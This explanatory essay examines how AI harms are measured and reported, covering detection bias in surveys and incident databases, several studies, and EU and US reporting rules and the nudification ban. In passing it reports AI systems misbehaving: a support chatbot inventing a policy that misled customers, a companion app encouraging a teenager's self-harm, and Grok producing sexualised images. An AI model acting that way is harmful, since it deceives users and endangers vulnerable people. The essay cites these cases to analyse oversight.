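CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports that in EY's survey of 975 executives, companies with defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30% fewer risks than less prepared companies. EY does not give this figure in its press release, and describes the link between responsible AI and business performance only as a correlation.

The 30% figure depends on what executives said about their own companies. An executive who wanted the company to look well run could overstate its principles and understate its problems. Anonymity reduces this motive, but executives can also sincerely believe a flattering account of their company. And because EY's "risks" include missed sustainability goals, 30% fewer risks doesn't mean 30% fewer people were harmed.

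Even if every answer was accurate, the principles may not have prevented anything. Companies with constant AI problems may have been too busy fixing them to write principles. Good managers could also have produced both the principles and the better record. Companies without principles were probably unusual in other ways too, since the average company had already adopted seven of the ten measures EY asked about.

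Other biases would make the benefit look too small. Some companies write principles only after something goes wrong, so companies with principles may have had more problems to begin with. Companies that look harder for problems also find more of them. Half the companies EY surveyed did not have a high level of visibility into how employees used AI agents, so their executives may not have reported some failures because nobody noticed them.

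### More recorded incidents but less harm

Suppose two electricity suppliers launch the same chatbot with the same fault, which quotes ten customers a day the wrong exit fee and costs each $100. One supplier checks a sample of conversations every week. It finds the fault after five days, searches its logs and identifies 40 of the 50 affected customers. The other supplier relies on complaints. Its fault lasts 100 days, and only 20 of the 1,000 affected customers complain.

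| | Monitored supplier | Unmonitored supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Customers harmed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of cases recorded | 80% | 2% |
| Incidents recorded | 40 | 20 |
| Customers' total loss | $5,000 | $100,000 |

The monitored supplier records twice as many incidents but causes one twentieth of the harm. Its record looks worse because it finds 40 times as large a share of its cases:

ratio of recorded incidents = ratio of harm × ratio of shares recorded

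2 = 0.05 × 40

The same calculation shows that EY's survey results are consistent with either a gap larger than 30% in actual problems or no gap at all. Companies with principles reported 0.7 times as many risks as the others. If they noticed 1.5 times as large a share of their problems, they had about 53% fewer problems (0.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.47). If they noticed or admitted only 0.7 times as large a share, they had just as many problems as the others.

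Monitoring can raise the number of incidents a company records internally while lowering the number that appear in public databases. If monitoring helps a company fix a fault in five days instead of 100, journalists have much less time to find it.

### Compliance in 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) searched 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026, for evidence of the safeguards set out in two EU laws and a voluntary US framework. One of these safeguards, Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release.

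| Who detected the incident | Incidents | Fully or partly compliant with Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 87.5% (21 incidents) |
| Journalists, users, regulators or other outsiders | 456 | 5.3% (24 incidents) |

The method partly guarantees this result. Software coded each incident from news reports and database fields, and for Article 72 it checked how the incident was detected and whether the reports contained words about monitoring. An organisation's discovery of its own fault therefore counted as some evidence of compliance. Mumtaz and colleagues' statistical test shows that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't rule out that this circularity produced the gap.

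The gap was much smaller under the US framework, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents and 58.1% of the others showed high or moderate alignment. That framework also includes monitoring, so the comparison is still partly circular. But its coding also counts other responses, such as withdrawing a product, which organisations did in 57.5% of all incidents.

The comparison also measures compliance rather than harm, so it doesn't show whether the 24 incidents hurt fewer people than the 456, or whether organisations with monitoring had fewer incidents in total. The sample includes only failures that became public, so it leaves out faults that monitoring caught early enough to avoid publicity. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways.

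A lack of evidence may only reflect what journalists write about. A news story about a chatbot's bad advice seldom describes the company's monitoring, but the coding can treat that omission as non-compliance. The 5% share of incidents detected internally also depends on the source. Automated monitors detected about 62% of faults in the generative AI cloud services that Yan and colleagues studied.

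The sample is a poor guide to generative AI because the researchers excluded scams, impersonation and other malicious misuse, which is the most common cause of generative AI incidents in the public record. They also judged past events against EU duties that companies did not yet have to meet.

### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studies how investors reacted when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It compares US companies by their ESG ratings, which score how well a company handles environmental, social and governance issues. It excludes technology firms to focus on companies that would use AI rather than develop it.

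The study starts from a model in which the chance of a damaging event is:

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the basic risk every company faces, z is how much a company uses AI, and s is how well it manages social risks such as privacy and product safety. Both z and s run from 0 to 1, and η sets how strongly AI use raises the risk at badly managed companies. If a company raised s from 0.2 to 0.6, the last factor would fall from 0.64 to 0.16, removing three quarters of its extra risk from AI.

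The formula assumes that better-managed companies have fewer AI failures. Ceccarelli and Wang tested whether share prices moved as expected under this assumption, but they did not test the assumption itself.

From the day before ChatGPT's release to ten trading days after it, shares in the lowest-rated fifth of companies did 2.9 percentage points worse than expected, while those in the highest-rated fifth did about 1 point better, a gap of about 4 points. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, where it came mainly from the social part of the ratings, particularly privacy and data security. The price of insuring against a steep fall in their shares also rose more for companies with weak social scores, which suggests that investors feared rare but large losses.

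These results show what investors expected when hardly any of these companies could have had an incident involving a product like ChatGPT. The ratings predate ChatGPT's release and did not measure red teaming, filters or human review of AI output.

An investor who bought shares in the lowest-rated of the companies most exposed to AI, and bet against the highest-rated, would have earned about 55% from January 2023 to December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as investors' reward for bearing the risk of an AI disaster. But shares in low-rated companies would also have recovered if investors had overestimated the danger and the feared incidents had not occurred. The study did not count incidents, so it can't show which explanation is right.

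### Published policies

A company's published policies are also a poor measure of its oversight. Sidhu and colleagues checked the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers for eight practices, including reporting channels, output monitoring and red teaming. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA each clearly described six. xAI described four, Google DeepMind two and Meta none.

On this measure, xAI had more oversight than Google DeepMind. But in early 2026 xAI's Grok made sexualised images of reporters and their colleagues, while Google's Gemini refused similar requests. xAI's policy describes classifiers for requests about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, which would not stop someone from making a sexualised image of a classmate. Sidhu and colleagues note that the frameworks don't show everything companies do internally, so Google may simply have published less. Either way, ranking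 the two companies by their policies would have wrongly favoured xAI on this harm.

### Who must report incidents

Reporting laws could replace some of this guesswork by requiring companies to disclose harm under the same rules. But the main laws cover few of the products described so far, and none requires companies to publish their incident reports.

| Rule | Who must comply | When it applies | What the public sees |
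|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 72 and 73: monitoring and incident reports | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
| EU, Article 55: incident reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Since August 2025 | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53: incident reports | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Now | No duty to publish reports |
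| New York's RAISE Act: incident reports | A similar group of developers | From 2027 | No duty to publish reports |

Article 72 requires providers (roughly, the companies that put AI systems on the market) to collect information about how their systems perform. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. Without Article 72, a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for problems.

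The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The starting date of Articles 72 and 73 did not change, but in practice the two articles cover no systems until those rules apply. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed the postponement on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

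Some of that preparation was unfinished in the summer of 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), several EU countries had not appointed the authorities they needed, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2027. Companies won't have to use its template, so their monitoring may be hard to compare.

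Even after these dates, the rules will not cover many familiar products. Chatbots that explain electricity tariffs, search engine summaries and companion apps are not normally high-risk. High-risk products already on the market will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendment should make some reports easier to combine. Companies will usually report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, not to a national authority, when a high-risk system is built on their own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform. The AI Office must also publish its decisions against companies it supervises, naming the company and any penalty, so the public will learn about some violations but not about incidents that lead to no decision.

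California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but its final version uses California's definition.

Suppose a teenager dies after a small company's companion app encourages him to harm himself. California's definition would probably exclude the death, because nobody stole or lost control of a model, the model did not deceive its developer, and the harm was not catastrophic in scale. The EU counts a death as a serious incident, but the app is not a high-risk system. If the app runs on one of the largest models, that model's developer might have to report the death under Article 55, if it learns of it. Otherwise,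 authorities may never learn of the death through these laws.

### The EU's nudification ban

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" applies to many more companies because it doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and also covers child sexual abuse material.

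A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Suitable safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They don't have to be perfect, but the provider must respond when it learns that people are bypassing them. A business or professional that deliberately uses an AI system to make such material also breaks the rule, even if the system is lawful. The AI Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though criminal law may still apply to them.

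For adults, the ban would apply only to images that show sexual activity or expose intimate parts of the body. The estimate of 3 million sexualised Grok images included images of people in swimwear or underwear, many of which would remain legal under this rule. Other laws may still apply to them, including the one under which the European Commission is investigating X.

It is too early to tell whether the ban works. X had already restricted Grok's public account in January, so anyone comparing the whole of 2026 with 2027 would credit the ban with a fall that happened months earlier. Researchers would need to compare the weeks before and after 2 December, and to have data on images that people make privately.

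Under a separate rule that applies from the same day, generative AI products that were on the EU market before August 2026 must mark their output in a form that software can read, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). This could help platforms find deepfakes, but people who make them with a modified open model can leave the mark out.

### Telling users that a chatbot is AI

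Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rule covers companion apps as well as customer service.

Requiring companies to tell users when they are talking to a bot should help most when users would otherwise be misled. Cursor's customers, for example, could have been more suspicious of the policy "Sam" invented if they had known that Sam was a bot. The rule would probably have done less for Adam Raine, who started using ChatGPT for homework and presumably knew what it was. People can become dependent on a chatbot, or accept its dangerous advice, while knowing that it is software. Disclosure also doesn't make the company check how the chatbot responds to someone in crisis.

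### Comparing countries

There is no before-and-after evidence yet that any of these rules reduces harm. Comparing strict countries with lenient ones would not show whether they do, because the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on local journalism and language. The databases over-represent events reported in English, so the United States could look more dangerous than a country whose local news isn't translated into English.

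Countries also share the same products. If an EU rule leads OpenAI to change ChatGPT everywhere, American users benefit too, so a comparison of the EU and the US will show no effect. Companies can also limit a change to certain countries. xAI, for example, promised to block some images only where they were illegal. Researchers would then see a difference between countries, but only if they could measure harm the same way in each.

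A court ruling in one country can also reduce incidents in others. The Munich judgment bars Google from repeating specific claims about two publishers, but if Google responded by checking all its AI overviews more carefully, people outside Germany would benefit too. Most of that improvement would not show up in a count of German incidents.

### The case for mandatory reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting often point to other industries. Mengesha and colleagues write that systematic incident monitoring has improved safety in aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and the monitoring of medicines. Sidhu and colleagues point out that industries with mature safety systems also collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for this. For example, if 30 pilots misread the same instrument and recover, investigators can use their reports to have it redesigned before a pilot crashes.

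Aviation supports the argument, but it doesn't show how well reporting would work for AI. Aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same decades, so reporting alone can't account for the fall in accidents. Authorities also know how many flights take off, and pilots usually notice when they nearly hit something. Nobody has a full count of chatbot conversations, and a customer who believes a wrong answer may never discover the mistake.

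Self-driving cars are a closer example. Using compulsory crash reports, Mengesha and colleagues found that crashes per mile had fallen, but they could not tell whether reporting caused the fall. Compulsory reporting would be an advance for generative AI even if it showed only the trend in incidents, because it could reveal cases that companies now settle privately.

People disagree about how much companies should have to report. The EU requires reports only of serious incidents, while researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued for reporting every incident and near miss. Small harms can add up, and a regulator that hears only about deaths will miss a fault that costs a million people $20 each.

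Broad reporting could be expensive, however. If a chatbot gave 100 users a day a damaging falsehood, it would produce 36,500 reportable cases a year. At half an hour per report, an authority would need about 11 full-time staff to read them, and more than 500 to cover fifty such products. Companies that feared a penalty for leaving something out would probably report doubtful cases too, and the authority could overlook a serious warning among thousands of trivial ones.

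Grouping cases by fault would reduce the work, but companies might group them differently. One company could report a single incident with 36,500 victims while another reported 36,500 incidents, which would make a table of incidents per company meaningless.

Existing forms also differ in what they cover. The European Commission's draft form includes a question about when an incident ended, but doesn't define whether this means the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the form focuses narrowly on harm to users, while the OECD's framework covers a wider range of people. The form's narrow focus is a serious gap for generative AI, because most victims in the public record were not using the product.

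Companies may also avoid looking for harm if each report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. The monitored electricity supplier would file twice as many reports as its careless competitor, so a regulator that based penalties on the number of reports would punish it more heavily. Regulators can avoid this by penalising companies that fail to monitor or hide what they find, and by not treating a high number of reports as proof of poor safety.

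The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for deaths and other serious injuries, which are rare enough to investigate individually. The requirement should cover any widely used product, since a companion app can contribute to a death even if the law doesn't classify it as high-risk. For minor faults, periodic totals would cost much less than individual reports. Each total would need to include the number of people affected, how the company found the faults and how much people used the product. Without this information, a large company that monitors carefully would look more dangerous than a small one that doesn't.
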